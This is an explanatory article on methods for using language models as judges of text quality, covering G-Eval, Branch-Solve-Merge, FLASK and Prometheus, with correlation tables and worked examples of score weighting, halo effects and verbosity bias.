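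Liu and colleagues noticed two faults in the numbers that judges gave. One digit, such as 3, often dominated, so the scores varied little and correlated poorly with people's. Judges also usually answered in whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. G-Eval therefore uses the probability that the model assigns to every possible score:

final score = sum of (each score × its probability)

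If the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.40, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.02, the final score is

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.40) + (3 × 0.45) + (4 × 0.08) + (5 × 0.02) = 2.62

For a second summary, the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.10, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.05, which gives a weighted score of 3.32. The most likely score is 3 for both summaries, so without the weighting they would tie.

GPT-4's output probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it answer 20 times and used the share of answers that gave each score instead. A G-Eval score from GPT-4 is therefore the average of 20 answers, which costs more than a single answer. For example, if one answer is 1, eight are 2, nine are 3 and two are 4, the final score is 2.60.

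### What each part added

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval, which contains 100 news articles with 16 summaries each. People had rated every summary for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. The table gives each method's correlation with these ratings, averaged across the four criteria. UniEval, an earlier method, uses a smaller trained model and treats each criterion as a question to answer.

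| Method | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.377 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.320 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.418 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, no steps | 0.500 | 0.407 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, no weighting | 0.502 | 0.446 |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised G-Eval's Spearman correlation by 0.113, several times as much as the steps or the weighting did with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval had a lower correlation than UniEval. The weighting helped more with GPT-3.5, raising the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

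A stronger model doesn't help with every task. On a set of chatbot replies called Topical-Chat, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.585 and GPT-4 averaged 0.588. But at detecting factual errors in very short news summaries, GPT-3.5 scored 0.406 and GPT-4 scored 0.537.

The small gain from the steps is also uncertain. The published average of 0.514 seems to be wrong, because the four correlations behind it average 0.523. Using 0.523 would raise the gain from 0.014 to 0.023, but more than half of that comes from fluency, where the correlation rose from 0.403 to 0.455. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that the GPT-4 responses Liu and colleagues had released for fluency came from a prompt without the steps. They also couldn't reproduce the published correlations from the released data and code.

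### Why one correlation rose without the weighting

Removing the weighting lowered GPT-4's Spearman correlation slightly but raised its Kendall correlation from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to ties, which Kendall's tau counts as neither correct nor reversed pairs. The version in common statistics software also removes some of the tied pairs from the total:

tau = (correct pairs − reversed pairs) / √(pairs the judge doesn't tie × pairs people don't tie)

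Suppose people score four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives whole-number scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so tau is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91. Weighted scores would break the tie, raising tau to 1 if they put the two middle summaries in the right order and lowering it to 0.67 if not. To match the original 0.91 on average, the weighted scores would have to get that pair right about 74% of the time.

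Weighting can therefore add information and still lower tau. However, Spearman's correlation is also higher for the tie (0.95) than for the reversed pair (0.80) in this example, so ties may not fully explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score responses from 1 to 9 in pairs where the better response was known. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and its weighted scores picked the better response in 72% of those ties. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B tied in 35% of pairs, and its weighted scores were right in 69% of those ties. Ties remained common on a scale from 1 to 99, at 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama. Across all the judges, prompts and test sets, weighted scores were more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

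The result seems to hold for newer small judges. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that weighted scores correlated better with human scores in most of their tests. They also tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale was best for at least one. Developers who want the best scale for their task will have to test several.

### Asking for an explanation

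Since G-Eval's form accepts only a number, the judge has no room to apply the steps in writing. Chiang and Lee tested whether that was a mistake. They used ChatGPT as the judge and averaged 20 answers for each summary. These are the Pearson correlations with people's ratings on SummEval:

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, number only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
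| No steps, number only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, number then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis then number | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The steps made the judge more accurate on three criteria and less accurate on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference on three criteria and lowered the correlation for groundedness (whether a reply uses the facts supplied to the chatbot) from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, since the steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

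Asking for an explanation helped much more. Averaged over the four SummEval criteria, the correlation was 0.39 with G-Eval's prompt, 0.50 when ChatGPT explained its score afterwards and 0.52 when it wrote an analysis first. Writing the analysis first also made the correlation less sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356 with G-Eval's prompt, but only from 0.635 to 0.589 with the analysis.

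Two of these results are puzzling. ChatGPT did better when it could answer freely, even though it still mostly replied with just a number. The wording of the free prompt may have helped, since it ended with a full question that repeated the scale. Asking for an explanation after the score also helped, even though the explanation can't have influenced a score that was already given. Chiang and Lee suggest that when the prompt asks for an explanation, the model gives a score that is easier to explain.

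They advised developers always to ask ChatGPT for an explanation or analysis, but the advice doesn't hold for every judge. Wu, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *SEEval*, compared G-Eval's prompt with two alternatives. One was Chiang and Lee's analysis before the score. The other, SEEval, has the judge explain the grading task to itself once for each criterion, including what the task means and how it relates to what the judge already knows. The prompt for every summary then includes this explanation. The table gives average Spearman correlations on SummEval, with a single answer per summary and no weighting:

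| Judge | G-Eval | Analysis before score | SEEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.524 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.562 |
| Command R+ | 0.505 | 0.462 | 0.521 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.520 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Analysis before the score hardly changed the results for the two Claude models and made Command R+ worse. SEEval was best for all four judges, but its lead over G-Eval was only 0.016 to 0.044. Text that a judge writes for itself before scoring can evidently help a little, although G-Eval's steps often don't.

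Wu and colleagues also measured how long weighting takes when a judge's probabilities are unavailable. With Claude 3 Sonnet, G-Eval took about 45 hours to score one criterion on SummEval with 20 answers per summary, and about 2 hours with one. The extra answers didn't improve G-Eval's Spearman correlation, which was 0.484 with them and 0.487 without. But when the judge wrote an analysis first, they raised the correlation from 0.496 to 0.530.

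Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Chiang and Lee. When their judges scored responses, probability-weighted scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, a large set of response pairs, accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Once a judge has written an explanation, it puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the weighting changes little. The two studies may disagree because Wang and colleagues had each judge write one explanation, whereas Chiang and Lee averaged over 20 separate answers, which preserved some of the judge's uncertainty.

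Small judges still needed explanations when they had to choose the better of two responses directly. Without an explanation, Mistral 7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 73.5% to 65.5%.

### Choosing the criteria for each question

With G-Eval, the developer chooses the criteria. That is practical for news summaries but not for a chatbot that answers questions about everything from travel to code. Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, had the judge choose the criteria for each question and then compare two answers in three stages:

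1. In the branch stage, the judge reads the question but not the answers, and lists up to five criteria with a short description of each. For a travel blog post about Hawaii, the criteria included relevance and clarity. For coding questions, they often included correctness and readability.
2. In the solve stage, the judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on one criterion, with instructions to ignore everything else. Each criterion gets its own call.
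3. In the merge stage, a program adds up the scores, and the answer with the higher total wins.

The judge scores the answers in both orders, and conflicting results count as a tie. With five criteria, this takes ten scoring calls, plus the one that lists the criteria.

Saha and colleagues compared this method with several simpler ones on the writing questions in MT-Bench, using the open model LLaMA-2-70B-chat as the judge. The last column shows how often the judge failed to choose the shorter answer when people had preferred it.

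| Method | Agreement with people | Verdict changed after swap | Shorter answer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | 0.43 | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| One overall score for each answer | 0.45 | 30.0% | 48.9% |
| List of criteria, judged together | 0.43 | 43.0% | 54.1% |
| Several overall verdicts, majority wins | 0.52 | 35.7% | 48.1% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 17.3% | 39.1% |

The third row is the most informative because the judge there also listed criteria but applied them all in one call. Agreement was no better than for a plain overall preference, so listing the criteria wasn't enough to improve it. However, taking the majority of several overall verdicts achieved most of the gain in agreement that came from applying the criteria separately. The clearest benefit of separate criteria was that verdicts depended less on the order of the answers.

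The method also reduced length bias, perhaps because a long answer's advantage on a criterion such as completeness counts only once.

GPT-4 gained much less. Its agreement with people rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and the share of verdicts that changed after the swap fell from 17.3% to 17.0%. The 300 pairs of answers came from only ten conversations, so a gain of 0.03 could easily be chance. LLaMA improved a lot on several other subjects. On science questions, its agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.72, the same as GPT-4's without the method.

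Adding up the scores gives every criterion the same weight, which can produce bad verdicts. Suppose the judge compares the landlord's polite notice, which gave the wrong day, with the blunt but correct one, and gives these invented scores:

| Criterion | Polite notice, wrong day | Blunt notice, right day |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the advice | 4 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
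| Tone | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 15 |

The notice with the wrong day wins, although every score is reasonable. Saha and colleagues also built a version in which the judge reads the separate scores and explanations and decides how to combine them. They report results only for adding the scores, which they found simple and effective.

### When judges confuse the criteria

Separate scores are only useful if the judge can tell the criteria apart. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found signs that GPT-3.5 confused them. Its SummEval scores for different criteria resembled each other much more than experts' scores did. Its scores for one criterion could even match the experts' scores for another criterion better than their scores for the same one.

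Such correlations are weak evidence by themselves, because a good summary tends to be good in several ways. Hu and colleagues therefore adapted CheckList's approach. They edited each of 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways. Each edit was meant to damage one quality without affecting unrelated ones. A judge should lower its score for the damaged quality, as in a directional expectation test, and keep its other scores the same, as in an invariance test. Forty annotators checked a small sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect.

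The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Edit | Criterion it should affect | Drop for that criterion | Drop for grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| A fact that contradicts the source | No contradictions | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| Invented details | No unsupported content | 2.17 | 0.41 |
| Sentences in a different order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.17 |
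| A missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The second row shows the most serious confusion. One original summary said that Josh wanted to buy a tablet and that his friend Brian preferred other brands to Apple. In the edited version, Brian called Apple the best brand. The new sentence was grammatical, but such edits lowered grammar scores by nearly three points. Spelling mistakes affected unrelated criteria less, lowering coherence by 1.16 points.

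GPT-3.5 also missed faults it should have penalized. One reordered summary began with Josh planning to call Brian "to talk about it", before mentioning any tablet. Edits like this barely lowered the coherence score.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing the intended damage but worse at leaving unrelated scores unchanged. Its SummEval scores still matched experts' ratings more closely, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.632 compared with 0.515. A judge's scores can therefore correlate well with human ratings on each criterion and still be unreliable for identifying which quality is at fault.

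More detailed definitions didn't help much either. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 definitions ranging from a criterion's name alone to a full rubric describing each score, and its scores hardly changed. Detail did help people, whose judgments of which criteria an edit affected matched the researchers' expectations 77% of the time with only the name and 94% with a detailed definition. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that more detailed instructions made judges more consistent across different prompts but only marginally more reliable.

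People also let their impression of one quality affect their ratings of others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 LLM judges of student essays with trained human raters and found no credible evidence that the judges had a stronger halo effect. It left the question open because the measurements depended heavily on the method. The same human raters' halo scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

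Some newer judges seem to separate the criteria better than GPT-3.5 did. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each judge's scores agreed across criteria, treating each criterion as a separate rater. The average was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, both close to the figure for experts. Crowdworkers gave nearly the same score on all four criteria. But the two models grouped the criteria differently from the experts, so they may still draw the wrong distinctions.

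Researchers now often score each criterion in a separate call to limit halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this by default and cites Hu and colleagues' work as one reason. However, the judges in that work were already given only one criterion at a time, so separate calls don't guarantee that a judge will score each criterion independently.

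## What does scoring by skill add to an overall score?

Unlike G-Eval, Branch-Solve-Merge adapts its criteria to each question, so a developer can't follow one criterion across thousands of prompts. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed list of 12 skills but has the judge score each response on only the three that its prompt most requires. With GPT-4 as the judge, the skill scores agreed with human scores somewhat better than a single overall score did, though giving the judge a reference answer improved agreement more.

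### Twelve skills, three per prompt

The skills belong to four broader abilities:

| Ability | Skill | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Logical robustness | Reasoning without contradictions or missed edge cases |
| | Logical correctness | The right final answer |
| | Logical efficiency | No redundant steps |
| Background knowledge | Factuality | Accurate, relevant and well-supported facts |
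| | Commonsense understanding | A sound grasp of how the everyday world works |
| Problem handling | Comprehension | Meeting the prompt's requirements |
| | Insightfulness | Original ideas |
| | Completeness | Enough breadth and detail |
| | Metacognition | Admitting uncertainty and limits |
| User alignment | Readability | Clear organization |
| | Conciseness | Nothing unnecessary |
| | Harmlessness | No prejudice or dangerous advice |

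Ye and colleagues collected 1,740 prompts from 122 datasets. The prompts include math problems, coding exercises, ordinary chatbot requests and attempts to trick a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. Each has a reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote if the dataset didn't supply one. GPT-4 also labeled each prompt's subject and its difficulty, from level 1 (everyday knowledge) to level 5 (expert knowledge).

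GPT-4 also chose which skills to score for each prompt. When it could pick any number, it attached general skills such as readability to most prompts, so the researchers limited it to three. They also shuffled the list of skills for every prompt because the order affected GPT-4's choices. People who checked 200 prompts accepted 95% of the choices, which suggests that the chosen skills were mostly relevant, but GPT-4 may have left out more important ones.

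### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose the test set contained the landlord's request for a notice about the water. GPT-4 would read the request, a correct reference notice and the descriptions of all 12 skills, and might choose comprehension, readability and conciseness. The judge would then receive the rubrics for those three skills, the request, the reference notice and the chatbot's notice, which says Thursday instead of Tuesday. The rubric for comprehension, slightly shortened, is:

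- 5: the response is relevant and meets every requirement
- 4: it is relevant but misses minor requirements
- 3: some major points are irrelevant or miss requirements
- 2: most key points are irrelevant, and major requirements are missing
- 1: the response is unrelated or misunderstands the prompt entirely

The judge has to write feedback on each skill before it gives the scores. The result might look like this invented example:

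| Skill | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Gives the wrong day | 3 |
| Readability | Clear and well organized | 5 |
| Conciseness | Mentions repairs that the landlord didn't ask about | 4 |

FLASK then averages the scores for each skill over all the prompts that test it, and can split the averages by subject or difficulty. If the chatbot often gets details of requests wrong, its comprehension average will be low however well it writes. An average of overall scores would hide that. The developer still has to read the feedback to learn about the wrong day, though. The scores also wouldn't reveal a rude notice, because none of the 12 skills covers tone.

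Some of the rubrics combine two requirements. A 5 for factuality requires both accurate information and reliable evidence or citations, so a correct answer without sources could lose points. A 5 for harmlessness requires the response both to avoid harm and to state the risks of the request.

### Agreement with people

For the meta-evaluation, ten students at KAIST, a South Korean university, graded four chatbots' responses to 200 of the prompts. The chatbots were GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, and the open models Vicuna and Alpaca. Three students graded each response on its three skills, without knowing which chatbot had written it. The students had the same reference answers as the judge.

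Ye and colleagues compared these grades with skill scores and with overall scores from 1 to 5. The prompt for the overall score closely followed Zheng and colleagues' direct scoring prompt and included the reference answer.

| Judge and method | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one overall score | 0.450 |
| GPT-3.5, skill scores | 0.449 |
| GPT-4, one overall score | 0.673 |
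| GPT-4, skill scores | 0.732 |
| GPT-4, skill scores without the rubrics | 0.696 |
| GPT-4, skill scores without written feedback | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, skill scores without the reference answer | 0.566 |

The most useful comparison for a developer is between the last row and the third. Skill scores without a reference answer did clearly worse than one overall score with a reference answer. A developer with time for only one improvement should probably write good reference answers rather than divide the score into skills. The size of the effect may be particular to this study, because the students saw the same references as the judge, and a wrong or unusual reference could have biased both in the same direction.

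More than half of GPT-4's gain over an overall score came from the rubrics. That is a little surprising, since Hu and colleagues later found that adding a full rubric hardly changed GPT-3.5's scores. The rubrics may have helped GPT-4 more than they would have helped GPT-3.5, but with only 200 prompts, a difference of 0.036 could also be partly due to chance.

GPT-3.5 gained nothing from skill scoring, whereas in Branch-Solve-Merge the weaker judge gained the most. One possible reason is that FLASK's judge scores all three skills in a single call. The weaker judge in Branch-Solve-Merge didn't improve with a single call either.

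The comparison also puts the overall score at a built-in disadvantage. The students had graded each response by skill, so the researchers copied its overall score to all of its skills before calculating the correlation. Suppose the students gave a response 5 for readability, 4 for conciseness and 2 for comprehension, and the judge gave it an overall 4. The calculation would compare 5, 4 and 2 with 4, 4 and 4, and no single number could have matched all three grades. A judge that scored by skill could even gain some correlation just by scoring readability higher than logic, since most responses deserved that.

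GPT-4's 0.732 therefore shows that its skill scores contain information about the skills, which is FLASK's purpose. It doesn't show that combining those scores would give a better judgment of the whole response. Testing that would require people to grade responses overall.

GPT-4 was also much better at judging some skills than others. The table's first two columns give Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among the students and among three runs of GPT-4. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the students'.

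| Skill | Students with each other | GPT-4 with itself | GPT-4 with students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.896 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.784 | 0.747 |
| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.656 | 0.507 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.329 | 0.223 |

Logical correctness applies to prompts with a definite answer, and the judge was given that answer. For readability, the students barely agreed with each other, so it is unclear what scores a good judge should have given. Ye and colleagues attribute the low agreement to subjectivity. Another likely cause is that nearly all the responses were readable. GPT-4's average readability scores for the four chatbots on the full test set ranged only from 4.43 to 4.86, and when scores vary so little, small disagreements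 lower the alpha a lot.

GPT-4 was again far cheaper and faster than people, costing $0.06 and taking about two seconds per query, compared with $1.30 and more than four minutes for a person.

### Subquestions for the hardest prompts

The rubric for a skill is the same for every prompt, so it can't include details specific to one prompt. For FLASK-Hard, a subset of 89 expert-level prompts on topics such as chess, math theorems and law, Ye and colleagues made the grading specific to each prompt. A language model wrote up to five subquestions for each prompt, and people filtered them.

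One of their examples of expert-level difficulty is a legal question about a nightclub on a pier. The manager ignored complaints that the building was wobbling, and officials had cited the club for safety violations. The pier collapsed and killed 28 people. Charged with manslaughter, the manager argues that a failure to act isn't enough for a conviction. Subquestions for this prompt might be:

1. Does the response say how the court will decide?
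2. Does it explain whether the manager had a legal duty to act?
3. Does it take the earlier safety citations into account?

This is almost a checklist, except that the judge scores each subquestion from 1 to 5. A 4 means that the response is about as good as the reference answer, and a 5 means that it is better. This scale is awkward for narrow questions, such as whether the response states how the court will decide, because a response can hardly do that better than the reference. Later methods switched to yes-or-no answers, and some left the whole checklist to a model, without human filtering.

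Chatbots scored lower with the subquestions than with the ordinary skill rubrics. Ye and colleagues conclude that the subquestions are stricter because their requirements are more specific. The scale may explain part of the drop, since a response that only equals the reference gets a 4.

Even with the ordinary rubrics, the FLASK-Hard prompts lowered scores for logic much more than scores for presentation. GPT-4's average for logical correctness fell from 4.22 on the full set to 3.00, and Bard's fell from 3.48 to 1.70, while GPT-4's average for readability rose slightly. These averages are rough. The harmlessness averages on FLASK-Hard are all multiples of 1/12, which suggests that only 12 prompts tested that skill.

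### The same answer in more words

Ye and colleagues hoped that narrower criteria would also reduce verbosity bias. They had GPT-3.5 make its own FLASK-Hard responses wordier without changing the content, then measured how often the judge's score changed. Overall scores changed most often, followed by skill scores and then scores on subquestions.

The skill and subquestion results leave out completeness and conciseness, because those skills are supposed to depend on length. This is reasonable, but it makes the comparison uneven. The judge's instructions for the overall score include considering depth and level of detail, and that part can't be removed from a single score afterwards. Some of the extra steadiness in the skill and subquestion results may come from leaving out the skills most affected by length. The measure also rewards steadiness of any kind, so a judge that gave every response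 a 3 would do perfectly on it.

The researchers also correlated the average length of 12 models' responses with the models' scores for each skill:

| Skill | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Insightfulness | 0.763 |
| Completeness | 0.737 |
| Harmlessness | 0.540 |
| Factuality | 0.395 |
| Logical correctness | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | −0.725 |

They take the low figure for logical correctness as a sign that scoring skills separately limits verbosity bias. The result for insightfulness is harder to explain, because its rubric rewards original ideas and doesn't mention length, yet its scores had the strongest correlation with length. The verbosity test didn't exclude it. Better models may write longer answers and also have better ideas, so the correlation doesn't prove bias. But a developer who sees a chatbot's insightfulness score rise should check whether its answers have become longer.

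### What the profiles revealed in 2023

In mid-2023, some researchers were reporting that small open models trained on the output of commercial ones had nearly caught up with them. They relied largely on overall preferences. The skill scores gave a different picture of two such models, Vicuna and WizardLM, both trained on responses from GPT-3.5:

| Skill | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
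| Logical robustness | 3.94 | 2.26 | 2.41 |
| Logical correctness | 3.77 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| Factuality | 3.90 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Insightfulness | 3.28 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| Conciseness | 4.56 | 4.36 | 4.45 |
| Readability | 4.86 | 4.65 | 4.72 |

The open models had learned to write much like GPT-3.5, but they were far worse at reasoning and had less knowledge. Ye and colleagues note that Gudibande and colleagues also found in 2023 that such models copied style better than facts. The models are long out of date, but the result shows what an overall score can hide.

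The profiles also suggested what might improve particular skills. In a family of open models called Tülu, increasing the size from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved the logical skills quickly, while metacognition stopped improving after the smallest size. Further training of Vicuna on human preferences raised its scores for the three logical skills by less than 0.1 point each and lowered its scores for all the others. The logical gains are small enough to be noise, but the 0.34-point loss in insightfulness is less likely to be noise.

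The reliability of a skill profile depends on the judge. GPT-4 graded its own responses as well as the other models', sometimes against reference answers it had written, so its top scores on most skills should be treated with some caution. Its ratings of Bard and GPT-3.5 also differed from the students'. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5 higher on every skill except insightfulness and completeness, while the students preferred Bard on those two skills and four others, including logical correctness and factuality. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 favored GPT-3.5's style. If so, this bias also affected its scores for skills unrelated to style.

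Scoring by skill doesn't help much with a skill that the judge lacks. When an early version of Claude replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the measured gap in logic and factuality between the open and commercial models became much smaller, although the students' grades had confirmed a large gap. Ye and colleagues suggest that Claude wasn't good enough at logic and facts to grade them.

### Are the skill scores independent?

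If a judge's opinion of one skill affects its scores for the others, the profile will be misleading. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces research on this halo effect back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. It also defines the effect more broadly, as any correlation between ratings of two independent qualities. That definition is difficult to apply to FLASK because its skills aren't independent. A chatbot that misunderstands a question will usually get the answer wrong too, and should then lose points for both comprehension and logical correctness.

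FLASK's prompt could easily produce a halo effect, since the judge writes about three skills at once. The only safeguard is an instruction that the scores "should be orthogonal", meaning that performance on one skill shouldn't affect the score for another. Hu and colleagues found that this kind of instruction barely helped. They also had judges list the relevant faults before scoring, check their own evaluations afterwards, or read the definitions of other criteria, but none of these worked reliably.

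In the most telling test, the prompt left the criterion blank. Grammar mistakes and contradictions still strongly affected the judges' scores, much as they did when the prompt named an unrelated criterion. This suggests that judges have a default idea of quality that affects their scores whatever the prompt asks for. GPT-4's scores for different criteria even seemed more alike than GPT-3.5's.

The FLASK scores show that the halo effect isn't overwhelming. Alpaca, which wrote short answers, averaged 2.62 for completeness and 4.43 for conciseness. A judge that repeated one general impression couldn't have produced that gap. But completeness and conciseness are nearly opposites, so they are probably among the easiest skills to tell apart.

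*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had judges give an overall preference along with separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models compared, style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while conciseness scores correlated only weakly. The judges may have given style too much weight, or they may have judged the style better whenever they liked the answer. The correlation fits both explanations. It could also arise because the scores are for whole models, and a better model may well be better in both style and overall quality.

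Scoring each criterion in a separate call is the most promising remedy for the halo effect so far. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this on student essays from Brazil's national high school exam, which are scored on five criteria. It estimated the score each judge should give each essay, based on the essay's quality and the judge's severity, then checked whether a judge that scored an essay too high on one criterion also tended to score it too high on the others. When six inexpensive judges scored all five criteria in one call, the median correlation between these errors was 0.31. With separate calls, the median was 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. For FLASK, this would mean three calls per response instead of one. The experiment was exploratory, and a weaker halo effect doesn't guarantee more accurate scores.

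Overlapping scores can also be useful. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), LLM judges graded search results separately on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, then combined the grades into one relevance label. Topicality was essential but not sufficient, and the other criteria made the final label more robust. The method's ranking of search systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, the highest in a 2024 competition. The method also worked with models as small as Llama 3 8B. It was more lenient than people, but about equally so for every system, which had little effect on the ranking.

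## Can a small open model be trained to grade by a given rubric?

FLASK depended on GPT-4, and its skill scores became less trustworthy when an early version of Claude was the judge. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) tried to end that dependence by training a small open model, which anyone can download and run, to grade by whatever rubric the user supplies. Their model, also called Prometheus, graded well by new rubrics when the rest of the test resembled its training data. On other tests it agreed with GPT-4 much less closely, and later trained judges have shown a similar weakness.

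### Why not keep using GPT-4?

Kim and colleagues had three objections to using GPT-4 as a grader. OpenAI didn't disclose how the model worked, which put fair evaluation under a for-profit company's control. OpenAI could also change the model without notice, so researchers might not be able to repeat an evaluation. Finally, GPT-4 was expensive. Grading 1,000 responses from each of 16 models could cost more than $2,000, or about 13 cents per response.

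Their own results support the second objection. On one test set, scores from repeated runs of GPT-4's June 2023 version correlated with each other at 0.925, while scores from the March and June versions correlated at only 0.833.

Some open judges already existed, but they applied a general idea of quality. *PandaLM* (2023), for example, introduced a judge that reads two responses, names the better one, explains why and writes a reference response of its own. A developer couldn't ask it which response was more playful or easier for a child to read. Developers could ask this of open models without judge training, but the Llama 2 models often failed to give a score in a form that a program could read.

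### The Feedback Collection

To teach a model to follow many rubrics, Kim and colleagues needed examples of grading by many rubrics. They had GPT-4 write nearly all of them, in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 five-level rubrics by hand.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time, chosen at random, and asked it to invent a new one and then paraphrase it. After ten rounds they had 1,000 rubrics.
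3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for which the criterion mattered, along with a reference answer that would earn a 5. This made 20,000 instructions.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score, and feedback explaining each score. This made 100,000 graded responses.

In the last step, GPT-4 was given a score and wrote a response that deserved it, instead of grading an existing response. The collection therefore has exactly 20,000 examples of each score, so a model can't do well in training by guessing the most common one. GPT-4 was also instructed to use as many sentences as the reference answer. Most responses were about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long whatever their score, so the model had little chance to learn to favor longer answers.

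PrometheusEval's *Quick Start*, a guide to the software for running these judges, includes a typical rubric. The criterion is whether a chatbot shows empathy and emotional intelligence when a user expresses emotions or faces a difficult situation. The five levels, slightly shortened, are:

- 5: it excels at recognizing emotion, and its replies show a deep understanding of the user's situation
- 4: it consistently recognizes emotion and responds suitably, with occasional lapses in depth
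- 3: it usually recognizes emotion and tries to be empathetic, but may miss the point or lack depth
- 2: it sometimes acknowledges emotion, but often without enough empathy
- 1: it ignores the user's emotional tone or replies insensitively

This rubric is far more specific than "helpfulness". But words like "sometimes", "usually" and "consistently" describe a chatbot's behavior over many conversations, and the judge is given only one response. It therefore has to infer what level 3 looks like in a single reply to someone who has just been through a breakup.

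Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on this collection. The input is the instruction, the response, the rubric and the reference answer. The model learns to write feedback, then a fixed marker phrase, then the score, so the score can depend on the faults described in the feedback. For the landlord's notice, a developer would supply the request, a faithfulness rubric and a correct notice as the reference answer.

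### Agreement with people

The most quoted result is Prometheus's Pearson correlation of 0.897 with the scores of nine paid annotators. GPT-4 reached 0.882 and GPT-3.5 only 0.392. The comparison used 45 responses, each with its own rubric. Kim and colleagues drew them from MT-Bench, Vicuna Bench (a set of 80 chatbot questions) and a new test set built the same way as the Feedback Collection.

With so few items, the first two figures are a tie. A rough 95% interval for a correlation r from n items comes from converting it to

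z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both ends back. For Prometheus, z is 1.457 and the margin is 0.302. The results are:

| Judge | Correlation with people | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.897 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| GPT-4 | 0.882 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.392 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

Because the judges graded the same items, comparing them directly would be somewhat more sensitive than comparing these separate intervals, but a difference of 0.015 could still easily be due to chance.

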